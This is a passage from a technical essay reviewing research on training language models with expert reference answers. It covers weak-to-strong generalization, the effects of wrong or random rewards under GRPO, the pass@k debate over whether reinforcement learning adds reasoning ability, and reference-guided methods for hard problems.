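Training works to reduce the very disagreement that an improvement requires. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put a limit on the improvement in classification:

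$$\big|\,D(\text{truth}, \text{student}) - D(\text{truth}, \text{teacher})\,\big| \le C\sqrt{D(\text{teacher}, \text{student})}$$

$D$ measures how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ, and $C$ is a constant. A student that imitates its teacher perfectly has the same error as the teacher, and one that stays close to the teacher can't be much better or worse. The paper therefore recommends choosing an accurate teacher and not training too long. In tests with small models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, more capable teachers produced more accurate students.

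A similar limit applies to calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A student that imitates an overconfident teacher too closely becomes overconfident itself. This is less of a problem in reference matching with right-or-wrong rewards, because the references usually don't state how confident the experts were.

The limit on accuracy relates the student's final predictions to the teacher's, but it doesn't explain how a student becomes more accurate than its teacher rather than less. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, attribute the improvement to pretraining. They represent a task as a direction in a space with many dimensions. In 10,000 dimensions, a random starting direction typically has a correlation of about 0.01 with the right one. For hard enough tasks, a student that starts from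 a random direction learns almost nothing, even from correct labels.

In their model, pretraining finds the main direction of variation in unlabelled data. If that direction is close enough to the task's direction, training on a flawed teacher's labels makes the student more accurate until the teacher's systematic bias prevents further improvement. The limit on the remaining error includes a term proportional to the square of that bias. In simulations of 2,000 steps, students with a good start soon became more accurate than their teacher and levelled off, then slowly returned toward its error rate. This agrees with Burns and colleagues' finding that long training removes some of the gain.

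They also tested real language models, using 154 copies of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B saved at different stages of pretraining. The teachers had about a billion parameters, and the task was to predict which responses are more helpful or less harmful. Roughly the first 15 copies of Pythia failed to surpass the teacher. Later copies succeeded, and their accuracy rose before levelling off. A simple probe's accuracy at reading the relevant concept from a copy's activations predicted that copy's later success better than its general skill at predicting text did.

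Some of that correlation probably came from the experiment's design, since the students were simple classifiers on top of a frozen model and could use only what such a probe can read. A teacher's errors are also harder to fit when the model is frozen than when a developer trains all of a policy's parameters. But the results fit the elicitation view's claim that the extra accuracy comes from what the model learned before it saw any of the teacher's answers.

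### Which errors survive

Averaging can recover at most what the experts collectively know, including what follows from combining their facts. Only misfit lets a model draw on knowledge that none of them has. Averaging doesn't remove errors that the experts share, while misfit doesn't remove errors that the model can easily represent.

| Error in the references | Averaging | Misfit |
|---|---|---|
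| Random slips | Removes it | Removes it |
| One author's simple mistaken belief, when others cover the same subject | Removes it if the questions don't reveal who wrote the reference | Leaves it |
| A crude rule that all the authors use and the model cannot easily represent | Leaves it | Reduces it |
| A simple mistaken belief that all the authors share | Leaves it | Leaves it |

A language model with billions of parameters can represent almost any rule, so in practice misfit depends on what it can learn from limited training. The model cannot learn thousands of unrelated errors from a few thousand right-or-wrong rewards, but it may learn to give the answers in a familiar textbook, including any mistakes the experts took from it.

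## What happens when the reference answers are wrong

Wrong reference answers should do little harm if training only draws out what a model already knows, but if training pulls the model toward the people who wrote the answers, it should learn their errors. Researchers can test this by deliberately including wrong answers in the references. In the best-known result, from *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialized in mathematics, for matching answers they had labelled as wrong. Its score on MATH-500, a standard test, rose by 24.1 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for training on correct answers.

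### Gains without correct answers

Shao and colleagues made the wrong references by sampling 64 answers to each training question from the model before training and taking the most common one. They kept only the questions on which this answer was wrong, so training rewarded wrong answers the model was already inclined to give. They also tried two rewards that used no reference.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points, from 49.4%) |
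|---|---|
| Matching the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Matching the model's own most common answer, right or wrong | 27.1 |
| Matching a wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Coin-flip rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the model must already have had the ability behind that gain. Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to what they call code reasoning, in which the model writes a short Python program in the middle of its answer and predicts the output, although it cannot run the program. Before training, the model did this in 65% of its responses and was right in 60.9% of those, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training with the flawed rewards raised the frequency to about 90% or more. Even without this training, making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15.0 points.

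Random rewards can strengthen such a habit because GRPO limits how far a token's probability can move before the next round of sampling, often to about 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.9 can fall to 0.72 before it reaches the limit, but its upper limit would be 1.08, which is above the maximum possible probability of 1. The limit therefore blocks some decreases in the probability of common tokens but no increases, so the model becomes even more likely to write what it already tends to write. When Shao and colleagues removed the limit, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain.

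This is literally elicitation, but it depends on the model already having a useful habit to strengthen. The sentence about Python lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. Wrong and random rewards almost never improved Llama models or OLMo, another family of open models. Even for Qwen, rewarding correct answers worked clearly better on AIME 2025, a competition whose questions were written after the model's training data ended. The other rewards changed Qwen's score there by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

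That last result suggests that Qwen may have seen some of the older test questions in pretraining. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable reinforcement learning results to such contamination, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that flawed rewards lead Qwen to give memorized answers. The second paper's evidence is partly circular, because it assumes that Qwen had memorized the answer to any question it began answering correctly during training.

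In a 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues warn that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The summary of the conference version recommends training with flawed rewards as a routine control. Without that control, a higher score after training on expert-written answers is weak evidence that those answers contributed anything.

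### Wrong answers that were right

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 of the supposedly wrong references in Shao and colleagues' data and found that 8 were right. Some questions had several valid answers, but the answer key listed only one. In other cases, the checking software failed to recognize the correct answer in a different notation.

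They then cleaned the whole set. GPT-5 Pro listed every valid answer to each question, a program compared the "wrong" reference with that list, and GPT-5 looked for matches the program had missed. This removed 16.4% of the references and left 12,769 questions. In a final sample of 100 cases checked by hand, GPT-5 had made no mistakes.

The true share may still have been higher than 16.4%, because at that rate a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more right answers only about 1% of the time. Any right answers that remain in the cleaned set would make wrong references look less harmful than they are.

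Zhu and Kang trained the same Qwen model on the cleaned set. It scored lower after training on wrong answers than after training on correct ones, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, another competition. Training on wrong answers drew out no more ability than rewarding the model for putting any answer in the box, and on some tests it drew out less.

The model trained on wrong references still did better than the untrained model when each had a single try. With more tries it did worse, with pass@k up to 6.1 points lower, while training on correct references raised pass@k. Wrong references therefore made some correct answers harder to reach, which is a more serious problem for the elicitation view than a smaller gain would be.

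The training records suggest how this happened. The model earned 149% more reward on the wrong references than on the correct ones, because the wrong references were answers it already tended to give. Its outputs also became less varied. Zhu and Kang describe a loop in which the model is rewarded for mistakes it already makes and stops trying alternatives. The model's average score peaked after about 200 of 600 steps and then declined, much as Burns and colleagues' student models lost accuracy with longer training.

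The damage grew with the share of wrong references, from 1.5 points when 10% were wrong to 9.8 points when all were. Zhu and Kang also tried five published modifications of GRPO with half the references wrong, including one designed for unreliable rewards. None beat ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points on every test, and all remained 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on correct answers.

These results correct Shao and colleagues' claim but do not reverse it. This model scored about 10 points lower when all the references were wrong, so much of its gain from correct references did not depend on their being correct. The rest of the gain, which did require correct references, is what matters for accuracy beyond formatting.

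### Errors that people made

The best evidence on human errors comes from database queries. BIRD is a collection of questions about databases, each with a reference query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data. Zhu and Kang reviewed 600 of its training questions by hand and corrected 372 of them, or 62%. One researcher proposed each correction, another checked it, and a third helped settle disagreements.

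Zhu and Kang then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original and the corrected versions. A query earned the reward if it returned the same result as the reference query. On a separate test set that others had corrected, training on the originals gave 5.7 to 12.1% lower accuracy than training on the corrected versions. A version of GRPO designed to compensate for a known error rate did not reliably help, even though they gave it the references' error rate of 62%.

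The share of original references that needed no correction is a poor estimate of their authors' skill. It was only 38% of the 600 training references. In the test set, which comes from the same collection, the reviewers corrected 161 of 498 questions, or 32%, which would put the authors at 68%. The training and test questions may differ in quality, and so may the reviewers' strictness. A model trained on the original references could therefore answer more than 38% of similar questions correctly without having surpassed the authors.

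A correction also doesn't always mean that the author lacked knowledge. Many questions in such collections are ambiguous, and the author may have written a good query for one reading. Other corrections fix slips that the author would notice on a second look. A fairer comparison would have the authors answer the test questions again, with the corrected wording, and score their answers the same way as the model's.

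The gap of 5.7 to 12.1% measures how much the errors lowered the models' scores, but it doesn't show whether the models overtook the authors. It also indicates only roughly how many errors the models copied. A model that could answer every question correctly and then learned every error in the 600 references would lose 62 points on those questions, far more than the models lost on the test. But a real model would get many of those questions wrong anyway, so copying the errors would lower its score less.

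### Training on eight problems

If reference answers mainly bring out abilities a model already has, the model should need very few of them. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained several models on just eight mathematics problems with correct answers, repeated throughout training, and measured the gains when the training reward stopped rising.

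| Model | Steps until the reward levelled off | Gain on MATH-500 (points) | Gain on science questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 | 7.0 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 | 3.9 |

At the same step, models trained on 2,048 problems were no better on the mathematics tests. Eight final answers contain almost no mathematics, so nearly everything that produced these gains must have come from the models. Some of the improvement probably came from learning to give answers in the expected form. In Shao and colleagues' tests, the untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B scored only 3.0% on MATH-500, which suggests that it often failed to do this.

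Rahman and colleagues also replaced some references in a set of 2,048 with the model's own most common wrong answers. When up to 30% of the references were wrong, most models did about as well as with correct ones. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science even when 70% were wrong. Llama's results in those subjects got worse once half the references were wrong, and so did Qwen's on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining text.

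The rewards during training help explain the difference. Qwen's reward fell as the share of wrong references grew, so it was not simply learning to repeat them. On mathematics, Llama's reward stayed nearly the same whatever the share, so it learned wrong answers about as easily as right ones. Llama had also reached a perfect reward on the eight problems much sooner than Qwen, with little improvement elsewhere. Rahman and colleagues conclude that Llama was memorizing.

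A second language model then judged whether the reasoning in each response supported the final answer. Even when Llama answered mathematics questions correctly, its reasoning supported the answer much less often than Qwen's did. If a model's answers don't depend on its reasoning, it can learn a wrong reference answer just by associating it with a familiar question. A model whose answers follow from its reasoning would have to find an argument that leads to the wrong answer, which is usually harder.

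To test this explanation, the researchers prepared versions of a Llama model for reinforcement learning. They continued its pretraining on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, fine-tuned it on 43,500 problems with full reasoning, or did both. They then trained each version with reinforcement learning on reference answers, 70% of which were wrong. Only the version with both changes improved substantially. Fine-tuning on reasoning without the extra pretraining brought no meaningful gain. The extra pretraining followed by fine-tuning on solutions without the reasoning brought a modest gain.

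Resistance to wrong references therefore seems to depend on what a model learned beforehand, as the elicitation view predicts. This means the result may not extend to specialist fields with little pretraining text, where even a strong general model may learn the mistakes in its references, as Qwen did on the graph puzzles.

Rahman and colleagues are more optimistic than Zhu and Kang, although both studies used the model's own wrong answers. At low error rates they differ mostly in emphasis, since a loss of 1.5 points can be described as small or as measurable. They disagree in substance at error rates of 50% or more, where Zhu and Kang found a substantial loss compared with training on correct references, while Rahman and colleagues stress that Qwen still improved on its starting point. The studies also used different problems and mostly different model sizes, and Rahman and colleagues kept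 only problems that the model solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts.

### Whether the policy ever makes the same error

A wrong reference has no direct effect unless the policy sometimes makes the same mistake. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) therefore tested two kinds of wrong reference separately. They call a wrong reference active if the policy has some chance of producing it, and inactive if it has none. An inactive reference only wastes a training question.

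They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small general model, on 800 mathematics problems and varied the share of wrong references. For the inactive kind, they used text the model was very unlikely to write. For the active kind, they let the model answer first, then used one of its wrong answers as the reference. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests and on three tests of science and general knowledge. Before training, the model averaged 24.8% on the mathematics tests and 27.7% on the other three.

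| Share of wrong references | Inactive: mathematics | Inactive: other subjects | Active: mathematics | Active: other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 60.9 | 38.2 | 56.8 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 58.0 | 37.0 | 52.6 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 57.2 | 35.5 | 49.1 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 54.7 | 35.0 | 46.7 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 51.8 | 21.7 | 25.8 |

With 90% inactive references, only 80 correct ones remained, and the model still gained 11.4 points in mathematics. With 90% active references, it ended below its starting point on both groups of tests. At intermediate proportions, the difference in mathematics between the two kinds is surprisingly small. The figures also fall unevenly, dropping 5.8 points when correct references were reduced from 720 to 560 but not dropping when they were reduced from 400 to 80. Chance differences between training runs probably account for some of this.

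Few references are strictly inactive in practice, because a language model gives almost any short answer some small probability. Zhu and Kang also trained with random whole numbers as reference answers, for instance between 1 and 1,000, and the model's accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. This is probably because GRPO strongly reinforces rare matches, even lucky ones. If each answer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching, about 1.6% of groups of 16 answers contain a match, or roughly 400 groups over the two passes in that experiment.

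Yang and colleagues noticed that training on correct references also helps on the questions with wrong ones. When half the references were wrong, the policy's most common answer became more accurate at first on both kinds of question, and on both it was soon right more than 60% of the time. Only later did the wrongly labelled questions fall behind. All questions share the same parameters, so an update that improves the algebra in one answer tends to improve it in others. In a simplified analysis, Yang and colleagues show that this benefit outweighs the harm as long as the share of wrong references stays below

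$$\rho_c = \frac{\gamma G_c}{\gamma G_c + G_n}$$

Here $G_c$ and $G_n$ are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly and wrongly labelled questions, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly learning carries over from one question to another. If the advantages are equally large and $\gamma$ is 0.5, the limit is one third. The analysis assumes that the policy starts out more likely to give the true answer than the wrong reference, which may be false when the wrong reference is a popular misconception.

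They used the early improvement to correct references during training. If the policy's most common answer to a question stays the same from one pass to the next and its share keeps growing, that answer replaces the reference. With half the references wrong, this raised average accuracy in mathematics from 35.5% to 41.9% for active errors and from 36.1% to 44.9% for inactive ones. In the run with active errors, more than 90% of the replacement answers were right. A developer could use the same rule to replace experts' answers with the policy's, but the rule would also reinforce any mistake the policy makes consistently and with growing confidence.

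### The point at which training makes a model worse

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether unreliable rewards only slow a policy's progress or change where it ends up. Their answer depends on a single number,

$$J = P(\text{reward} \mid \text{right answer}) - P(\text{reward} \mid \text{wrong answer})$$

A perfect grader has a $J$ of 1, and a coin flip has a $J$ of 0. If $p$ is the probability that the policy answers a question wrongly, GRPO changes it on average at the rate

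$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except $J$ is positive whenever the policy is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction. If it is positive, wrong answers eventually disappear, however unreliable the rewards are. If it is negative, they take over. A $J$ of 0.5 means only that training takes about twice as long. Rad and colleagues summarize this as "rate, not fate". They tested it by corrupting the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that was learning to write Python programs, and its accuracy on new problems rose or fell as the sign of $J$ predicted.

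For the physician in the earlier example, $J$ is at least 0.6 on subjects where her only errors are random slips on 20% of questions. For patients with failing kidneys, she recommends the wrong drug 90% of the time, so $J$ is −0.8 if the policy chooses only between that drug and the right one. Her reference answers can therefore improve the policy on most subjects while making it steadily worse on this one.

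The formula fits a single question less well. A written reference stays the same across attempts, so if it is wrong, a right answer never earns the reward. $J$ is then zero for an inactive error and negative for an active one. The policy can improve on such a question only through what it learns from other questions, which the formula leaves out. Zhu and Kang raise a similar objection to earlier work that flipped rewards at random.

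Their results also conflict with "rate, not fate". With half the references wrong, the rewards still favoured right answers overall, so on that view longer training should have closed the gap. Instead, accuracy on AIME showed signs of collapse after 400 steps. Unlike random flips, a wrong reference rewards the same wrong answer every time the question comes up, so the policy can memorize it.

### Errors that these experiments did not include

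Most of the wrong references in these studies were the model's own wrong answers, so the studies are better evidence about reinforcing a model's mistakes than about teaching it someone else's. In the data that Shao and colleagues built and Zhu and Kang cleaned, the untrained model's most common answer was wrong on every question by design. The model seldom answered these questions correctly, so the wrong references had few correct answers to suppress. In the general practitioner's case, by contrast, the model would usually name the right treatment for the rare disease, and her reference would penalize it for doing so. Rahman and colleagues' experiments are somewhat closer to her case, since their models could solve each problem at least occasionally.

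The errors were also mostly unrelated. A wrong number in a geometry problem does not help a policy predict the wrong number in a probability problem, so the policy has to learn most such errors one by one. The same share of wrong references could do much more damage if they all came from one systematic error, such as the physician's belief about kidneys. But many of an expert's errors would be inactive. The results with model-made errors could therefore understate or overstate the damage from real experts' errors.

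The BIRD references contain real human errors, but Zhu and Kang did not separate repeated misunderstandings from slips and ambiguous questions. They studied only mathematics and database queries, where answers can be checked definitively, and they note that open-ended subjects may behave differently.

A closer test would start from questions that the policy usually answers correctly. The researchers would use a single mistaken rule to change the references for one recognizable kind of question, as Mallen and colleagues did for their quirky models, and leave the other references correct. They would then train the policy by reinforcement learning instead of fine-tuning, and mainly measure its accuracy on new questions of the kind whose references were changed.

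## Whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning ability or makes existing ability reliable

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new reasoning ability or only makes it use existing ability more reliably. People often confuse this question with whether the expert who wrote the reference answer knows more than the model can already show in some of its attempts. Whether the model can surpass the expert depends on both.

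| | Author knows less than the model can already show | Author knows more |
|---|---|---|
| Training only makes existing ability reliable | The model can surpass the author | The model stays below the author |
| Training adds ability | The model can surpass the author, perhaps by more | The model can rise toward the author, and perhaps past her |

The general practitioner's rare disease is an example of training making existing ability reliable. Suppose the model names the right treatment in 30% of its attempts before training and in 95% afterwards, because training on her other answers taught it to recall facts more carefully. It has learned no new medicine, but it now does better than she does on this disease. So training can take a model beyond the expert who wrote the answers even when it only makes existing ability more reliable.

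Training that adds ability also doesn't have to add the expert's errors. If her reference answers on drug doses are correct, a model could learn from them to chain two calculations it could previously do only separately, without learning her mistaken beliefs about kidneys.

### What many attempts reveal

In April 2025, Yue and colleagues made the best-known case that reinforcement learning makes existing reasoning ability reliable rather than adding to it. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, the share of questions a model answers correctly at least once in k tries. They tested Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on six mathematics tests. They also tested two programming models and one model that answers mathematics questions about pictures.

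The trained models did better in all three areas with one try, but the untrained models overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, one of the mathematics tests, an untrained model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 tries.

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's success rate on a single try while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many tries. In a made-up example, a model starts with a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems, and training raises the chance to 100% on eight of them but lowers it to zero on the other two. Pass@1, the average success rate on one try, rises from 5% to 80%. With 256 tries per problem, though, the original model would almost certainly solve all ten, while the trained one would still solve only eight.

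The real models changed in a similar way. After training, there were more problems that they solved on almost every attempt, but also more that they never solved. In one run, pass@1 on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

On AIME 2024, the untrained model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. The untrained model also assigned the trained model's answers about the same probability as its own most likely answers, although this check covered only two problems with 16 answers each. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning draws on reasoning the model could already produce. By contrast, distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's worked solutions, raised pass@k well above the untrained model's.

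Yue and colleagues also tested whether the trained models fell behind only because their answers had become too alike. Sampling at a higher temperature restored the variety and helped slightly, but pass@k stayed below the untrained model's. Generating 32 answers per question during training instead of 8 also helped only a little. They leave open whether training on a much larger scale would change the result.

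### Longer training and sounder reasoning

*ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Liu, Diao and colleagues, argues that longer training can expand the range of problems a model can solve. According to Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, *ProRL* attributes the earlier results to training that covered a single subject, such as mathematics, and stopped before real exploration could begin. *ProRL* reports new patterns of reasoning after longer training but acknowledges some loss in pass@k. Both can be true, since a model may find new ways to solve some problems while losing its rare successes on others.

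Wen, Liu and colleagues object to pass@k because it also counts right answers reached through faulty reasoning. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the final answer and the written reasoning are correct. A language model with 8 billion parameters judged the reasoning, and the researchers checked its reliability by hand. On this measure, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did better after reinforcement learning than before at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

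They also explain why a reward for the final answer alone should improve the reasoning. Let $p$ be the share of the policy's answers with sound reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that sound reasoning earns the reward, and $\beta$ the chance that faulty reasoning does. In large groups, GRPO's average advantages are

$$A_{\text{sound}} = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad A_{\text{faulty}} = \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

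where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If 30% of the answers have sound reasoning, which earns the reward 90% of the time compared with 20% for faulty reasoning, the average advantages are about 1.0 and −0.43. Training then favours sound reasoning even though nobody checks it.

This result requires $\alpha$ to be larger than $\beta$, which is a reasonable assumption when the references are right. If a reference is wrong, sound reasoning will rarely lead to it, so most matches come from faulty reasoning. The signs then reverse, and the same training makes faulty reasoning more common, as it would on the physician's kidney questions.

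Lucky guesses probably don't explain all of Yue and colleagues' findings. They read the reasoning behind correct answers to school mathematics questions that each model solved, but in less than 5% of attempts. The untrained model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained model to 23 of 25. The untrained models also overtook the trained ones in programming, where a guess almost never passes all the tests. But the hand checks covered few questions, and the automatic judge may have made errors, so it is hard to say which measure is more accurate.

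The starting model and the amount of sampling may matter more. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning raised pass@k substantially over a wide range of $k$, so a model without reinforcement learning doesn't always do better when given enough tries. They attribute the difference from Yue and colleagues' results to their starting model, a newer Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, and to sampling 64 answers per question during training.

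### Building new skills from old ones

A model that can reverse a string of letters, and can also move each letter one place along the alphabet, may still fail to do one after the other. If reinforcement learning teaches it to combine the two, it has gained an ability, even though it could already do each step separately.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that reinforcement learning does add reasoning ability. In their experiments, a model that had practised combining skills in one task through reinforcement learning became better at combining skills in another. It had to know the second task's basic skills beforehand but did not need to practise combining them. Supervised training on the same data did not produce this improvement.

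In a comment on the work, they also say that the trained models' advantage in pass@k may shrink on easy problems but widens greatly on difficult ones. If so, a test made up mostly of problems the untrained model can already solve would miss much of the gain.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied the structure of solutions as well as their success rate. They used Countdown, a task in which a player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, and represented each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than they had trained on and build trees with shapes absent from training. The models learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones.

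Other researchers found much less of this. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often reached more than 69% accuracy on individual mathematical skills after reinforcement learning, but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that required two skills together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise concludes from exercises on data structures that practising the component skills alone is not enough.

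*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result that conflicts more directly with Yuan and colleagues' claim. Its models had to solve chains of three to five calculations, each of which they could do separately. Reinforcement learning helped a great deal if earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two, but brought no improvement otherwise.

*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates how much a few combined examples can matter. The task was to apply four functions in a row to a string of letters. With reinforcement learning alone, accuracy stayed below 3%. When supervised training on combined examples came first, it raised accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%, in half the number of training tokens.

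Two conditions help reconcile these results. The rewarded problems must require combining skills, which Yuan and colleagues' models practised in one task. The model must also solve such problems occasionally, because GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. A model that never solves them first needs another source of correct solutions, such as worked examples.

So far, the new abilities have been extensions of familiar ones. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models learned to write programs that simulate bouncing objects and could combine what they had learned in new ways. But they solved almost none of the problems with qualitatively new kinds of motion, such as perfectly repeating paths. *OMEGA* also found near-zero accuracy on most problems that needed a new strategy.

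### References that help with problems the model never solves

Training a model toward an expert's answers improves it when she knows more than it can show. Right-or-wrong rewards can't produce this improvement if none of the model's sampled answers ever matches hers. Adding easier problems may not help, according to *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration*, because the model then learns mostly from the easier problems and may become less able to solve the hard ones. Three studies from 2026 instead used written solutions to help models with problems they rarely or never solved.

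*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* needed very few of these solutions. The researchers sampled 256 answers to each training problem to find the problems that the model rarely or never solved. A teacher model wrote solutions to 20 to 43 of them, and the researchers fine-tuned the student model on these solutions before applying GRPO to a larger set of problems. They did this three times for each of five models.

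Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points, while the curriculum raised it by 9.8. Across the five models, the untrained versions failed to solve a total of 538 test problems in 256 tries. After the curriculum, 226 of these became solvable, while 38 that had been solvable went unsolved. A problem that a model solves very rarely can switch by chance, but that would not produce such a lopsided result.

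Some of the starting scores are suspiciously low, however. The untrained Qwen3-8B solved only 12.2% of the AIME 2025 problems in 256 tries, while *ExpRL* (Xiang, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) reports 43.1% in 16 tries for a model of the same name. The prompts or length limits may have lowered the untrained model's score. If so, part of the gain came from learning to answer in the expected form.

Wu and colleagues tested a model on 4,428 olympiad problems, with 64 attempts at each, using human solutions as hints. Each hint was the first 80% of the solution's sentences, which usually left out the final answer, and the model had to work out the problem itself. It solved 5.85% of the problems only with hints. But it solved another 3.61% only without them, so luck probably explains some of the problems it solved only with hints.

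The researchers then fine-tuned the model on its own correct solutions to hard problems, both with and without hints, and continued with reinforcement learning. The final model solved 70.0% of AIME 2024, compared with 67.1% after reinforcement learning alone. The advantage was 1.1 points on AIME 2025 and 0.5 on a harder test of 100 problems. These gains are modest and, with tests this small, could partly be due to chance.

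Xiang and colleagues trained a model on problems it had failed to solve in 64 attempts. The model saw only the problem. A judge, which was a copy of the model from before this training, compared each attempt with the human solution and scored from 1 to 5 how far it used the same techniques. The researchers rescaled this score to a reward between 0 and 1. An attempt with the wrong final answer could still earn half the reward for finding a useful approach.

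They also tried scoring each attempt at several points and rewarding each step by how much it changed the score, so that the policy could learn which steps helped. If the score is 0.25 after the second step and 0.5 after the third, the third step earns 0.25.

All the trained models in the table then went through the same second stage of reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards. HMMT is a student competition, and IMO-AnswerBench consists of olympiad problems with short answers.

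| Solved with one try (%) | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 46.5 | 51.4 | 40.6 | 31.4 |
| First stage: fine-tuning on the human solutions | 26.6 | 30.3 | 20.1 | 21.8 |
| First stage: right-or-wrong rewards | 56.0 | 58.8 | 42.9 | 35.3 |
| First stage: one score per attempt | 59.1 | 61.7 | 49.1 | 37.9 |
| First stage: scores along the way | 58.1 | 63.4 | 48.1 | 35.7 |

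Fine-tuning on the human solutions sharply cut the AIME 2025 score, to 6.0%, and the second stage recovered only part of the loss. Wu and colleagues also got poor results from fine-tuning on human solutions. Such solutions are short, skip steps and don't look much like the model's own reasoning. The same solutions helped when a judge used them for scoring, because the model could move toward the expert's approach in its own way.

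Reinforcement learning with one score per attempt made the model more reliable and slightly widened the range of problems it could solve. After the first stage, pass@16, the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, had risen by 0.7 to 4.9 points on the four tests.

The method depends heavily on having the correct reference. Xiang and colleagues measured how often the judge scored a wrong mathematics solution too high and how often it scored a right one too low, then averaged the two rates. The average error rate was 17.8% with the correct reference, 39.2% with none and 50.4% with a reference from another problem, which is no better than guessing. An expert's mistaken solution would address the right problem, so it could mislead the judge more consistently than an unrelated one.

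### What this means for exceeding the authors

If Yue and colleagues are right, a model's latent ability limits how far reinforcement learning can improve it, whatever the level of the expert who wrote the answers. Suppose the expert answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, while the untrained model answers 45 correctly on its first try and 90 correctly at least once in many tries. Training could in principle raise the model's first-try score to 90 without teaching it anything new. If the untrained model could reach only 60 in many tries, it would remain below the expert.

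In practice, training falls well short of this limit. Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, and each trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the untrained model's pass@256. On their view, a model may have more than enough latent ability to surpass the experts who wrote its training answers and still fail to do so.

If reinforcement learning can add ability, an expert may need to be right only about problems simpler than those the model learns to solve. An engineer who can reliably check three-step calculations might train a model that goes on to solve five-step ones. Park, Kaur and Arora's results make this plausible, since their models handled more numbers than they had practised with.

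The studies with written solutions offer less support for the idea that a model can surpass the person who wrote the solution. Wu and colleagues' olympiad problems all had human solutions. Even with most of the solution as a hint, the model solved only 70.8% of the problems in 64 tries, although the automatic checker rejected some correct answers. The references improved these models, but the models still performed well below the people who wrote them.

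Nearly all this evidence comes from tasks with one checkable answer. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) says reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is limited to such tasks, including mathematics and competitive programming. The reference answers for these tasks are usually right, so a model that matches them more often is also more accurate. The experiments therefore can't show whether added ability would help a model answer correctly despite a physician's mistaken reference answer or help it learn the mistake.

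Pass@k is also much less informative when there are only a few possible answers, because a model that varies its choice among four options, or among five drugs for a patient, will eventually pick the right one. Xiang and colleagues tested several versions of an 8-billion-parameter model on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test. The version they had fine-tuned on reference solutions scored lowest with one try, at 37.8%, but highest with 16, at 90.7%.

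## How the form of the reward treats an answer better than the reference

Under a right-or-wrong reward, an answer that improves on the reference scores the same as any other mismatch. But experts often write sentences or paragraphs, and a longer answer can agree with the reference in some respects and differ in others. Only 45.4% of Su and colleagues' exam questions, which came from many subjects, had a one-term numerical answer that a simple rule could check. For the rest, developers have to decide how to score the differences, and their choice determines whether a model gains or loses reward by improving on the expert's answer.

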